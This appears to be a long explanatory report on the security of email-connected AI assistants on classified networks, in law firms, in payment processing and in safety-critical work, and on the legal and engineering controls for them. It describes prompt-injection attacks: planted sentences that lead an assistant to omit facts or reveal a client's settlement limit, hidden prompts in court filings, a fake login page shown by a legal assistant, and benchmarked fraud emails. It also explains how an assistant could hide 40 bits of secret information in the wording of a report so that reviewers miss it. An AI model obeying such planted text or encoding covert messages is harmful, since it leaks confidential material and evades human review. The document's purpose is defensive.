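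People can also break a network's isolation by connecting other systems to it. Collins (2026), in *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'*, reports that an Accenture contractor connected an AI agent to a secure Pentagon network and then sent data to a high-risk website. A similar connection would undo a classified network's isolation, whether or not the Pentagon network was classified.

An assistant on an isolated network is suitable for searching and drafting if ordinary software enforces these restrictions:

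- The assistant has no connection to an outside network except through a guard.
- Its files, memory and search index stay within their compartments.
- Every summary carries the highest level and all the compartments of anything in the assistant's context, along with a list of sources. The order requires people who summarise classified material to carry its markings forward. The list has to come from software, since a planted instruction could make the model leave a source out.

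Even then, the assistant should not have access to files that identify human sources. An insider who obtained one name could cause a death, and officers can search those files themselves.

### Documents from outside the network

Analysts on classified networks also need foreign news, public reports and unclassified email. If an agency imports this material, outsiders can again reach the assistant through it. An attacker may not need an email address, only a web page that the agency is likely to collect. In 2008, malicious code crossed this kind of boundary when it spread from an infected USB drive to classified US military networks.

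A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, would stop the assistant from sending stolen files back along the route the document took, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant leave a missile test out of a summary. An analyst who read only the summary might never learn of the test.

A hijacked assistant could also leak secrets later, through a report that it drafts and officials approve for release. If it chose between two equally natural wordings in 40 places, its choices could carry 40 bits, enough to distinguish 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, messages. That is enough to identify any square about 21 metres across on the Earth's surface, so the wording could reveal the location of a hidden base. It would be difficult for the attacker to get a model to follow the code reliably, but a reviewer looking for secret words would find none.

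An assistant that reads imported documents is unsuitable if the same model process can also open classified files, or if anyone will make a life-and-death decision based on its summary before checking the original. It is suitable for translating and sorting imported documents if it cannot open classified files or change records, and if its output is marked as untrusted when passed on. If another model with access to secrets reads that output, the second model's drafts should never leave the network. A person who has read the sources should write any report for release.

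## Legally privileged and confidential client material

Unlike a classified network, a law firm can't block email from outsiders. Its lawyers have to read what the other side sends them, and the other side may have the most to gain from seeing the rest of the mailbox.

### Privilege, confidentiality and waiver

Legal privilege is a client's right to keep communications with a lawyer out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York set out the usual test. The communication must be between client and lawyer, its purpose must be to get or give legal advice, and the two must have intended to keep it confidential and done so. The related work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation.

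A lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality covers much more than legal privilege does. Under Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association (ABA)'s Model Rules, which most states have adapted, it applies to all information relating to a client's case, wherever it came from. A client's unpaid invoice is not normally privileged, so a court could order the lawyer to produce it, but the lawyer still may not leak it.

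A client who shows privileged material to an outsider can lose the privilege (called waiver), and the opposing party may then use the material in court. The privilege belongs to the client, but a lawyer's choice of software can cause the client to lose it.

An email-connected assistant exposes privileged and confidential client material to the AI provider, and an attacker may also get it by manipulating the assistant. A good contract with the provider deals with the first risk but does almost nothing about the second.

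### What the provider receives

Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to write roughly 31 documents on his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to. The FBI seized the documents, and Judge Rakoff ruled that neither privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' text and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that Heppner had waived privilege in anything from his lawyers that he shared with Claude, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

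Read literally, the footnote would also cover the company that hosts a law firm's email. Lawyers once worried that email, and then cloud storage, would destroy privilege, but courts settled on asking whether the lawyer had taken reasonable precautions, according to Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026). The law firm Venable also argues, in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), that saying AI use automatically waives privilege overstates the ruling. Rakoff suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use it.

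AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted work product. General waiver rules allow both results. Showing a document to almost any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection usually survives unless disclosure gives an adversary the document or makes that much more likely. An AI provider is rarely an adversary, although a thief working for the other side would count as one.

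A lawyer has a fairly good argument that privilege survives if the assistant runs under the same confidentiality terms as the firm's mailbox, but a poor one if the lawyer connects a personal chatbot account. Jacklin-Levin (2026) reports in *Watch out for AI’s potential impact on legal privilege* that the question has also reached courts outside the US, in South Africa and the UK.

Lawyers also hold the other side's secrets, usually under a protective order, which limits what each party may do with the documents it receives. Three rulings in 2026 applied such limits to AI:

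- In *Morgan v. V2X*, the court barred the parties from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it, according to *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026).
- In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred "open-loop" tools for all material exchanged in the case and required closed ones that protect the data, according to *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026).
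- In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a defendant kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex open them there. He said he had uploaded nothing. The magistrate judge ruled on 2 December that giving the program access was the same as submitting the files to it, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*.

The Tillman ruling interprets one clause in one order, and either side can still object to the district judge. But its reasoning would fit an email assistant well, because connecting a mailbox gives the assistant access to every attachment in it, including an opponent's confidential documents, before anyone asks a question. Tillman also admitted he could not certify what happened in the provider's backups, although the order required him to certify that he could delete the material.

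### The opponent's letter and the client's memo

Suppose the castings supplier sues Marta's firm. The firm's lawyer, Elena, has written a memo that recommends paying up to $2 million to settle. Her AI assistant can search her mailbox and draft replies but cannot send anything.

1. The supplier's lawyers send a long settlement letter. Among its points on procedure is a sentence saying that opening offers should equal 80% of the amount the client has authorised.
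2. Elena asks the assistant to draft a reply with a sensible opening offer.
3. The assistant finds the memo, follows the letter's convention and drafts an offer of $1.6 million.
4. Elena thinks the figure looks about right and sends the letter.
5. The other side divides $1.6 million by 0.8 and learns her client's limit.

That reply contains no line from the memo for a filter to find, and a qualified person approved it. The attack is far from certain to work, since the model may ignore the sentence or Elena may change the number. But the other side only has to write one sentence, and if Elena notices it, it will look like pushy negotiating.

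Ordinary defences work badly here because the sender is genuine, and Elena can't block the supplier's lawyers or leave their letters unread. Excluding outside mail would protect the memo but also stop the assistant from helping with the correspondence. David C's rule about privileges works better. The supplier's lawyers aren't allowed to see the memo, so a model that is reading their letter shouldn't have access to it either. Elena can type in the figure herself.

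Most lawyers would not risk their licence by hiding instructions to an AI in a document, but two in Brazil did so in a court filing in 2026. The hidden text told the court's AI system to contest the filing only superficially. The system detected it, and the court fined them about $16,000. In Connecticut, a man representing himself hid instructions in white type in his filings, and the judge sanctioned him even though the court used no AI to review filings. *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (SC Media, 2026) describes this as probably the first such sanction in the United States. According to *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026), the judge warned that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output".

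Both attempts targeted courts' software, so they are only indirect evidence about theft from an opponent. The supplier itself is more likely to try this than its lawyers are. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, point out that rules of professional conduct do not bind an opposing party who plants text in a letter or document. Dissent (2019), in *NY Appellate Court Slams Use of Hacked Email*, describes a litigant who went much further without prompt injection, improperly accessing about 12,000 of an opponent's privileged communications.

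Specialist legal software has had the same weakness. Lee and Wood recount how researchers hid text in a document, disguised the text as a witness's words, and gave the document to Vincent, the assistant in the legal research service vLex. When asked for the document's quotations, Vincent displayed a fake login page that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. vLex has fixed the flaw.

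### Whether privilege survives a theft

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), which Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Article V. Privileges*, a disclosure does not waive privilege if it was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. But the rule applies only to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. It would apply if Elena's assistant mistakenly included the memo in documents for the other side in a federal case, but probably not if it sent the memo to a criminal's server. The client would then depend on other law. Some states protect against waiver in more situations. Tennessee Courts' *Article V. Privileges*, for example, has the same three-part test without the federal limit.

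Virginia's courts distinguish inadvertent disclosure, in which the client unknowingly gives someone access to a document, from involuntary disclosure, in which someone else hands it over through crime or bad faith. A hijacked assistant doesn't fit clearly into either category, since it sends a privileged memo from the lawyer's own account but at an attacker's direction. The distinction may not matter much, because according to LexBlog, the client keeps the privilege in either case only if it took reasonable precautions.

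The closest precedent is *Harleysville Insurance Company v. Holding Funeral Home* (Jones, 2017), in which an insurer's investigator put a privileged file in an online folder, not realising that an outside organisation already had a link to it. The link reached the opposing lawyers, who downloaded the file without telling the insurer. A magistrate judge found that the insurer had waived privilege because the folder had no password. The district judge disagreed and found the insurer's precautions reasonable.

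That is encouraging for a careful firm, but the insurer's lawyers didn't learn until late October that the opposing lawyers had opened the folder in June 2016. They found out when they came across the file on a thumb drive from the other side. The opposing lawyers conceded that they had read the whole file and shared it with the lawyers on both sides of a related criminal case.

Courts also decide document by document whether privilege survives. Hinshaw's *NY Appellate Court Manages Litigation Issues Stemming From Pilfered E-Mails* describes a New York husband who kept privilege in emails his wife had taken, except for one printed page he had left in a shared room. Press coverage of stolen documents can also waive privilege in them, according to a 2018 ruling cited by LexBlog.

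Elena can improve her position by asking for an order under Rule 502(d), which lets a federal court declare that disclosures connected with its case don't waive privilege in that case or in any other US court. An order could keep the memo out of evidence, but the supplier would still know about the $2 million.

### Reasonable efforts with a known weakness

Rule 1.6 requires "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised disclosure, so a leak alone does not prove a violation. Under the ABA's official comment, whether efforts are reasonable depends on the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, the cost and difficulty of those safeguards, and how far they would hamper the lawyer's work. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority has a more strictly worded rule, which does not mention reasonable efforts and requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs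 confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents.

ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a generative AI tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. This requirement mainly concerns the AI provider. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and covers agents with access to email and client files. It tells lawyers to limit that access, and forbids letting an agent send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review. It also says that relying on general marketing assurances does not count as reasonable efforts.

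None of this settles whether a lawyer may use an assistant known to be open to manipulation. One argument for allowing it is that every tool lawyers use has known weaknesses. Criminals break into email accounts, for example. Regulators accepted email and cloud storage without requiring perfect security, and the insurer in *Harleysville* kept its privilege despite using a folder with no password. A lawyer who saves hours on correspondence can also charge the client less.

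LLRX's *Prompt Injection: What Lawyers Considering Agentic AI Must Know* (2026) argues that current agents are often too risky for sensitive matters. It calculates that 10,000 attempts, each with a 0.01% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of causing at least one breach. Few lawyers will face 10,000 attacks, and the chance falls to 1% for 100 attempts. But the 0.01% rate is also optimistic, since it is a twentieth of the single-attempt rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5. The article's claim that the duty of confidentiality "focuses on the result, not the mechanism" is less convincing, because the American rule concerns a lawyer's efforts to prevent disclosure.

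Smart speakers are a better comparison for AI assistants than email is. Some listen for commands by default and may let the vendor overhear a client meeting. According to the Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505*, the ABA recommended that lawyers turn off the listening feature but did not ban the devices. When a weakness is publicly known and a simple precaution would remove most of the danger, a lawyer who skips the precaution will struggle to defend that choice as reasonable.

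A simple precaution is to keep an email assistant from handling the opposing party's text together with the client's confidential material. A lawyer who does this can credibly argue that they made reasonable efforts to protect confidentiality, even though the model can still be manipulated. After EchoLeak and ReLeak, connecting an assistant with default settings to a whole mailbox would be much harder to defend. None of the 2026 rulings described here involved a manipulated assistant, so these are predictions about what courts and regulators will decide.

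### Patients and journalists' sources

Elena can tell her client that the other side might reach the memo through her assistant, and a company with its own lawyers can weigh that risk against a lower bill. Patients rarely get such a choice. A clinic's mailbox receives messages from anyone and holds diagnoses that can't be made secret again once they leak. Bush and Gray write that a leak of electronic health records through prompt injection would be a breach under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and that the organisation would have to notify people. Notification helps a patient watch for fraud, but it does little for one whose employer has learned of a psychiatric illness.

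Journalists' sources are in an even worse position. A newsroom invites tips from strangers, who can include the people a source is exposing. Shield laws, where they exist, limit a court's power to make a journalist name a source, but they don't help once an assistant has leaked the name. The source may lose a job or go to prison and had no say in the newsroom's software, so no assistant should be able to read mail that could identify a confidential source.

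### Which matters can have an assistant

Law firms already separate their files by matter (one case or piece of work for one client), and they can separate assistants the same way. Suppose Elena has 40 cases, each with a different opponent. If one assistant searches her whole mailbox, every opponent has a possible route to all 40 clients' files, for a total of 1,600 possible routes. Giving each matter its own assistant and account cuts this to 40. Those 40 are the worst, however, because each leads to the file that the opponent wants.

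Giving each matter its own assistant is enough only when outsiders have little to gain and a leak would do little harm, as with a routine company filing. A contested case also needs separate assistants within the matter. One can handle letters from the other side without access to legal advice, while another searches the advice but cannot send data out, including through links and images. The assistant that searches the advice needs this restriction because clients often forward the opponent's letters to ask what their lawyer thinks, so mail between client and lawyer also contains text the opponent wrote.

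Even then, Elena should read every letter from the court or the other side herself, since a planted sentence could make the assistant's summary leave out a deadline. Her firm also needs a contract that bars the provider from training on client material, and the firm must check each protective order and each client's instructions before connecting the assistant to anything.

No assistant should be connected to the mailbox in these cases:

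- The client has refused, or a court order forbids it or requires a promise about deletion that the firm cannot honestly make.
- A leak could cost someone their life or liberty, as when a defendant is secretly cooperating with prosecutors.
- The opponent is a government or a company that could pay skilled attackers.
- The firm cannot separate incoming mail from legal advice. This will rule out many lawyers who work alone from a single mailbox, although they can still use an assistant with no access to it for research on published law.

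## Payments and changes to payment details

Nobody can recall a leaked memo, but a bank can sometimes recall a payment. Whether that makes payments a safer job for an assistant depends on which part of the job it does. Paying a supplier takes four steps:

1. **Reading the invoice:** finding the supplier, the order number and the amount.
2. **Preparing the payment:** matching the invoice to an order and filling in a payment for someone to approve.
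3. **Changing the payee's details:** editing the firm's record of the supplier's bank account.
4. **Releasing the money:** giving the bank the final instruction.

A mistake in reading a request or preparing a payment loses no money until someone releases the payment. A false account number in the supplier's record is worse than a single bad payment because it redirects the payment for every later invoice, including those that arrive long after everyone has forgotten the email that caused the change.

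### The fraud that already works on people

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive, often from that person's real email account, and asks for money to be sent to a new account. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims lost $3.05 billion this way in 2025, up from $2.77 billion the year before. They filed 24,768 complaints in 2025, with an average loss of about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Victims sent most of the money by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

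These figures measure the harm the fraud does when its usual targets are people. Nobody counts the fraudulent emails that clerks delete, so we can't tell from the figures how easily people fall for the fraud, or whether an assistant would do better or worse than a clerk.

Victims also don't have much reason to be optimistic about getting their money back. In 2025, banks acting on FBI requests froze 58% of the money at stake in 3,900 cases. But those cases covered all kinds of fraud, and there were less than a sixth as many as there were complaints about business email compromise alone.

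In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a criminal's account. The receiving bank had frozen the same account after a fraud in Missouri the month before, so it asked the sending bank to confirm the wire instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank recalled the money. The recovery depended on luck, because the criminal happened to reuse an account. The city could have caught the fraud itself by confirming the instructions before paying.

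### A changed account number, step by step

Suppose a criminal takes over the mailbox of Marta's castings supplier. He sends her a genuine invoice for $84,000, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving his own account number. If her assistant can perform all four steps, the money may be gone before she has read the email. Ordinary software and a few office rules could stop the attack at several points:

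1. The assistant reads the invoice and the note. Nothing stops the attack here, because the invoice is real and so is the sender's address.
2. The assistant prepares a payment to the new account. The payment software keeps a list of confirmed payees, accepts account numbers only from that list, and rejects this one.
3. The assistant tries to change the supplier's record. The software does not let it, and opens a request for a clerk instead. The clerk calls the supplier on a number that the firm had before the email arrived. The supplier has not changed banks, and the attack ends.
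4. If the clerk skips the call and edits the record, the payment still needs a second employee to release it. The second employee can catch the fraud only if the screen shows that the account changed yesterday and that nobody has confirmed it. Otherwise the payment and the record match perfectly.
5. If the second employee approves it as well, a cap of $5,000 on the first payment to any new account limits the loss to $5,000.
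6. A three-day delay on that first payment gives the supplier time to object, provided the firm has told someone there by phone. The criminal would read and delete an email.

The list of confirmed payees is only as reliable as the phone call used to check each account before adding it. Because the firm places the call, a criminal who can imitate the supplier's voice gains nothing unless he also controls the number the firm dials. He could try to get his own number on file by writing a month earlier to say that the supplier's accounts department has a new phone line. Software should therefore protect suppliers' phone numbers as strictly as their bank account details, and the assistant should not be able to edit either.

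This check is cheap. If 12 suppliers change banks in a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the firm spends three hours on calls, or $120 at $40 an hour. The average loss in the FBI's figures is about a thousand times that annual cost.

None of these controls catches an inflated total on an invoice from a confirmed supplier. The software can catch that only by comparing the invoice with the order and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

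### Agents that checked the records

Some models check a suspicious request without being told to. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, built simulated workplaces full of files, chats and emails, and tried to trick AI agents working in them. Their email attacks went through five designs:

1. Emails from trusted senders asked for passwords and similar secrets. The agent flagged them immediately.
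2. The emails used ordinary business language, but the false values they contained included suspicious words. The agent refused to use them.
3. An email from the team's treasurer asked for an update, with realistic values. The agent compared them with five other files, found that the files all agreed with each other and not with the email, and identified the request as a likely business email compromise.
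4. The email told the agent to copy values from a file that the researchers had planted. The agent noticed that this file disagreed with the rest and rejected it.
5. The researchers put a fraudulent bank routing number in two sets of meeting notes, an audit trail, a list of payees and a casual reminder email. Every source now agreed, and the agent accepted the number.

The first four results are encouraging, and many busy clerks would not have opened five files. The fifth attack is harder than it sounds for an outsider, who can send an email but can't normally edit a firm's meeting notes or list of payees. But the assistant could make those edits for him. If it saves notes from supplier calls and updates records from the mail it reads, a criminal can get the same false number into several places over a few weeks, and the assistant will later find that number in each record it checks. Cross-checking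 protects a firm only if there is at least one record the assistant can't change.

In the finished benchmark, email attacks succeeded in 45% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. Most cases involved leaking data or damaging files, not payments. The researchers had refined the attacks until they worked, and newer models have since replaced all five. The rates are therefore a poor predictor of how often attacks would succeed against a current assistant, but they show that an agent that catches crude fraud may still miss a more careful attempt.

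Wei and colleagues also found that the sender's role mattered more than their rank. A request from the treasurer, who would plausibly need the data, succeeded, while a broader request from the chief financial officer failed. For an assistant, a routine note from the supplier's usual contact may be more dangerous than a fake message from the boss, which is often the focus of staff training.

### Approval tied to an amount and a payee

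European law already requires a technical check at the moment of payment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally use strong customer authentication for electronic payments, which means at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments the rules add "dynamic linking". The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the approval must be valid for those alone. One way to do this is for the payer's device to compute a code

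c = f(K, amount, payee),

where K is a secret key stored on the device. The bank computes the same code from the payment it has received. If anyone has altered the amount or the payee since the approval, the codes differ and the bank refuses the payment.

This protects well against an assistant that goes wrong after the approval. If Marta's finance director approves €84,000 to the castings supplier, a hijacked assistant can't use that approval to pay €94,000 or to pay someone else. It also can't approve a payment itself, as long as it has no access to the director's phone.

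The code gives almost no protection against an assistant that went wrong earlier. If the assistant drafted the payment with the criminal's account number, the director's phone shows that number, and the code will be valid for the payment the criminal wanted. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. Batch payments increase the risk, because one code can cover the total and all the payees, and a single changed account among sixty is easy to miss.

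Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a transfer. This would expose a criminal who used an account in another name. But a mismatch produces only a warning, which the payer can ignore, and companies can opt out of the check for batch payments.

Strong authentication also has exemptions, including one for payees the customer has put on a trusted list at the bank and one for certain secure corporate payment systems. A firm should find out which of its payments need a person's approval before it relies on this control.

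### Signed mandates for agents that buy things

Payment companies are now building similar checks for purchases by AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, launched in September 2025 with more than 60 supporters, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user agreed to. In the current version, as Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* describes it, a purchase with the user present ends like this:

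1. The user signs a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate.
2. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. That company verifies it and returns a payment credential.
3. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the purchase matches the one it offered and starts the payment.
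4. Both sides keep receipts, which they can use in a dispute.

If the user will be absent, they sign limits in advance, such as which merchants and items the agent may choose. Ordinary software verifies the signatures, so a planted email can't widen those limits. The email can still influence what the agent buys within them, or lead the agent to propose a bad purchase that the user then signs.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets approved agents sign their requests so shops can tell them apart from other bots, and Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token issued for a particular agent. Both schemes confirm which agent sent a request, but a hijacked agent would pass because it is still the approved agent and has its token.

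Mandates would do little to protect the payment of Marta's $84,000 invoice. AP2's first version covered "pull" payments such as cards, where the merchant collects the money. Business email compromise mostly uses wires, where the payer sends the money and the criminal falsifies the account number it goes to.

### Who bears the loss

AP2's stated aim is to supply "supporting evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability", but it doesn't determine who pays when a purchase goes wrong. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, the loss under the specification is expected to fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if a decision that the purchase depended on was wrong. An agent has no money, so anyone claiming for its error would have to claim against whoever operates or supplies it, which is a matter for contracts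 and courts.

The signed evidence can help either side. If the agent spent more than the mandate allowed, the user can prove it. But if a planted message persuaded the agent to suggest the wrong product and the user signed, the merchant has proof of consent, and the user may find it harder to get a refund than without a mandate.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* points out that American rules on correcting payment errors, card-network liability and fraud detection all still assume that a person starts the payment. The error-correction rules protect consumers, so they would not help Marta's firm anyway. For business wires, most US states let a bank leave the loss with the customer if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that it had agreed with the customer. In Europe, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise,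 but a payment that the finance director approved on her own phone will usually count as authorised, even if a criminal deceived her.

Until courts decide otherwise, a firm should assume that it will bear the whole loss from any payment its assistant prepares and its staff approve. It should ask its insurer whether its fraud policy covers a payment that software started, and get the answer in writing.

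### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in the largest theft so far to involve a victim's own AI tool. The attack did not start with an email to an assistant. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. In September, a fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who later ran a "coding test" that contained malware. On 20 October, the hackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

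Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the AI tool was the only new part of the hack. The other steps used a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". He is right that the case is poor evidence about prompt injection. It is also unclear how much the AI tool mattered, since hackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have found another way to reach his colleagues.

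The theft is better evidence about the last of the four steps. Anyone with the right credentials could get withdrawals signed, and four minutes is too short for a person to notice and react. An hourly withdrawal limit, enforced by software that those credentials could not change, would have reduced the loss however the hackers got in. By 3 November, less than half of the stolen assets, about $2.85 billion, had been frozen or intercepted.

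### Which steps an assistant may perform

| Step | May an email-connected assistant do it? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | Yes | The payment software ignores bank details in emails and attachments |
| Preparing payments | Yes, as drafts | The account number comes from the confirmed record, and the amount matches the order and the delivery |
| Changing payee details | No | It may open a request, which an employee confirms by calling a known number |
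| Releasing money | No, apart from small capped purchases | Two employees release supplier payments |

An assistant saves almost as much time with these restrictions as without them. In a year, Marta's assistant can help with all 4,800 invoices and has to stay out of only 12 bank account changes.

The firm could also let ordinary software release routine payments, as long as the assistant can't edit the records that the software checks. Each payment would have to go to a confirmed account, match an order and a delivery, and stay under a cap.

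Small purchases can be an exception because the firm can afford to lose the money. If the assistant has a prepaid card that works only at two stationery shops and is loaded with $200 a month, the worst an attacker can do is waste $200 a month on stationery. The card issuer has to enforce those limits, and the assistant should not be able to top up the card.

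## Safety-critical tasks

A prepaid card with $200 on it limits a firm's loss to $200, but no cap limits the harm when nobody reads a message about a gas leak. A safety-critical task is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause major environmental damage. Few organisations would let an AI assistant run a reactor, but email reaches safety-critical work in more ordinary ways:

- **Maintenance requests:** a driver reports soft brakes, and a planner decides how soon a mechanic will look at them.
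- **Clinical referrals:** a family doctor describes a lump, and a hospital clerk puts the patient in the urgent or the routine queue.
- **Dispatch:** a care home sends a new address for tomorrow's oxygen delivery.
- **Permits to work:** a contractor asks to open a pipe, and a supervisor confirms in writing that staff have drained it and locked the valves.
- **Plant alarms:** monitoring software emails the on-call engineer when a tank gets too hot.

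In any of these jobs, an assistant could cause a death just by getting a priority, an address or a valve number wrong, even if it leaked no data and operated no machinery.

### Safety integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 gives engineers a way to state how reliable an electronic system must be when it carries out a safety function. A safety function is an action that keeps equipment safe in a particular danger, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar (IEC, 2022).

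Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and higher levels require greater reliability. The target failure rates below come from the software company itemis.

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed rarely) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
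| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The required level depends on the danger. In another of IEC's examples, an unprotected machine would kill about one person every 10 years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower that to about one person every 800 years.

The standard can apply to software that only informs people. IEC's list of safety-related systems includes "information-based decision support tools where erroneous results affect safety".

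### Three hundred thousand hours without a failure

Even the lowest level is hard to prove by testing. For a function in constant use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If failures strike at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is low enough, the test must be so long that a system right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

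e^(−T/100,000) = 0.05, so T = 100,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300,000 hours.

The rule of three applies here too, with hours in place of attempts. One copy of the system would have to run for 34 years without a dangerous failure, or 100 copies for 125 days. A single failure would raise the required total from about 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Vendors often replace their models within 125 days, and the new model would need its own test.

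A firm can test an assistant's reliability faster by replaying recorded messages. Suppose a plant gets one real alarm by email each week and an assistant overlooks one in 1,000, or one failure per 168,000 hours, which is within SIL 1. Confirming that rate would take about 3,000 alarms in a row without a miss. One plant would need 58 years to receive that many, but a vendor that collected 3,000 old alarms from many plants could run them through the assistant in a day. The result would hold only for alarms like the ones in the collection.

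For conventional software, engineers also examine the program itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, explains why this works poorly for AI. An ordinary program's structure partly matches that of the problem it solves, so testers can choose cases that cover both, but most AI trained on data has no such match. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the report's text in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

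The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random, as when a relay wears out, but an attacker can choose when to cause a failure. An assistant could run for 300,000 hours without failing because nobody had attacked it, then fail on the first message from someone who had practised on another copy.

For the same reason, a vendor can't show that an assistant meets SIL 1 by citing the 2.0% of scenarios in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, even though SIL 1 allows a rarely needed function to fail up to 10% of the time. The factor of 80 in IEC's example depends on the danger and the failure occurring independently, so that they seldom coincide. An attacker can make them coincide, for instance by leaving a misleading message in the mailbox and waiting for the tank to overheat.

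### Guidance and standards for AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as dams and traffic signals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate published this guidance in December 2025. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK also took part.

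The agencies reached this conclusion because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. These reasons apply even if nobody attacks the system, and the agencies list prompt injection as a further risk. CyberScoop gives the example of a water treatment plant, where a model might misinterpret unusual sensor readings.

The guidance is voluntary and covers operational technology, which doesn't include a hospital's referral inbox, although the same reasons apply there. The agencies also don't say whether sorting an engineer's mail counts as a safety decision. They expect companies to use language models on their business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a standing connection back in. With such a design, a hijacked assistant couldn't open a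 valve, but it could still mislead the people who operate the plant.

Binding requirements are further off. In October 2026, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin found no existing standard for building AI into safety-critical systems (*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*). ISO and IEC are drafting one, TS 22440. Its first part will set requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period on the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

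IEC 61508 is nearing its third edition. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* predicts publication in early 2027. The draft described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* requires firms to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards. A plant that lets an assistant read outside mail would therefore have to consider messages planted by attackers. The draft refers firms to separate security standards for ways to defend against them.

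### Advising and controlling

TR 5469 sorts AI by how closely it is involved in a safety function. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D it is so well separated that it has no effect.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can check class I with existing standards and class II with extra methods. No known methods reduce the risk of class III enough, so it can be used only at level D. According to TR 5469, deep learning models will probably fall mostly in class II or III. A language model that reads any text a stranger sends it seems to belong in class III.

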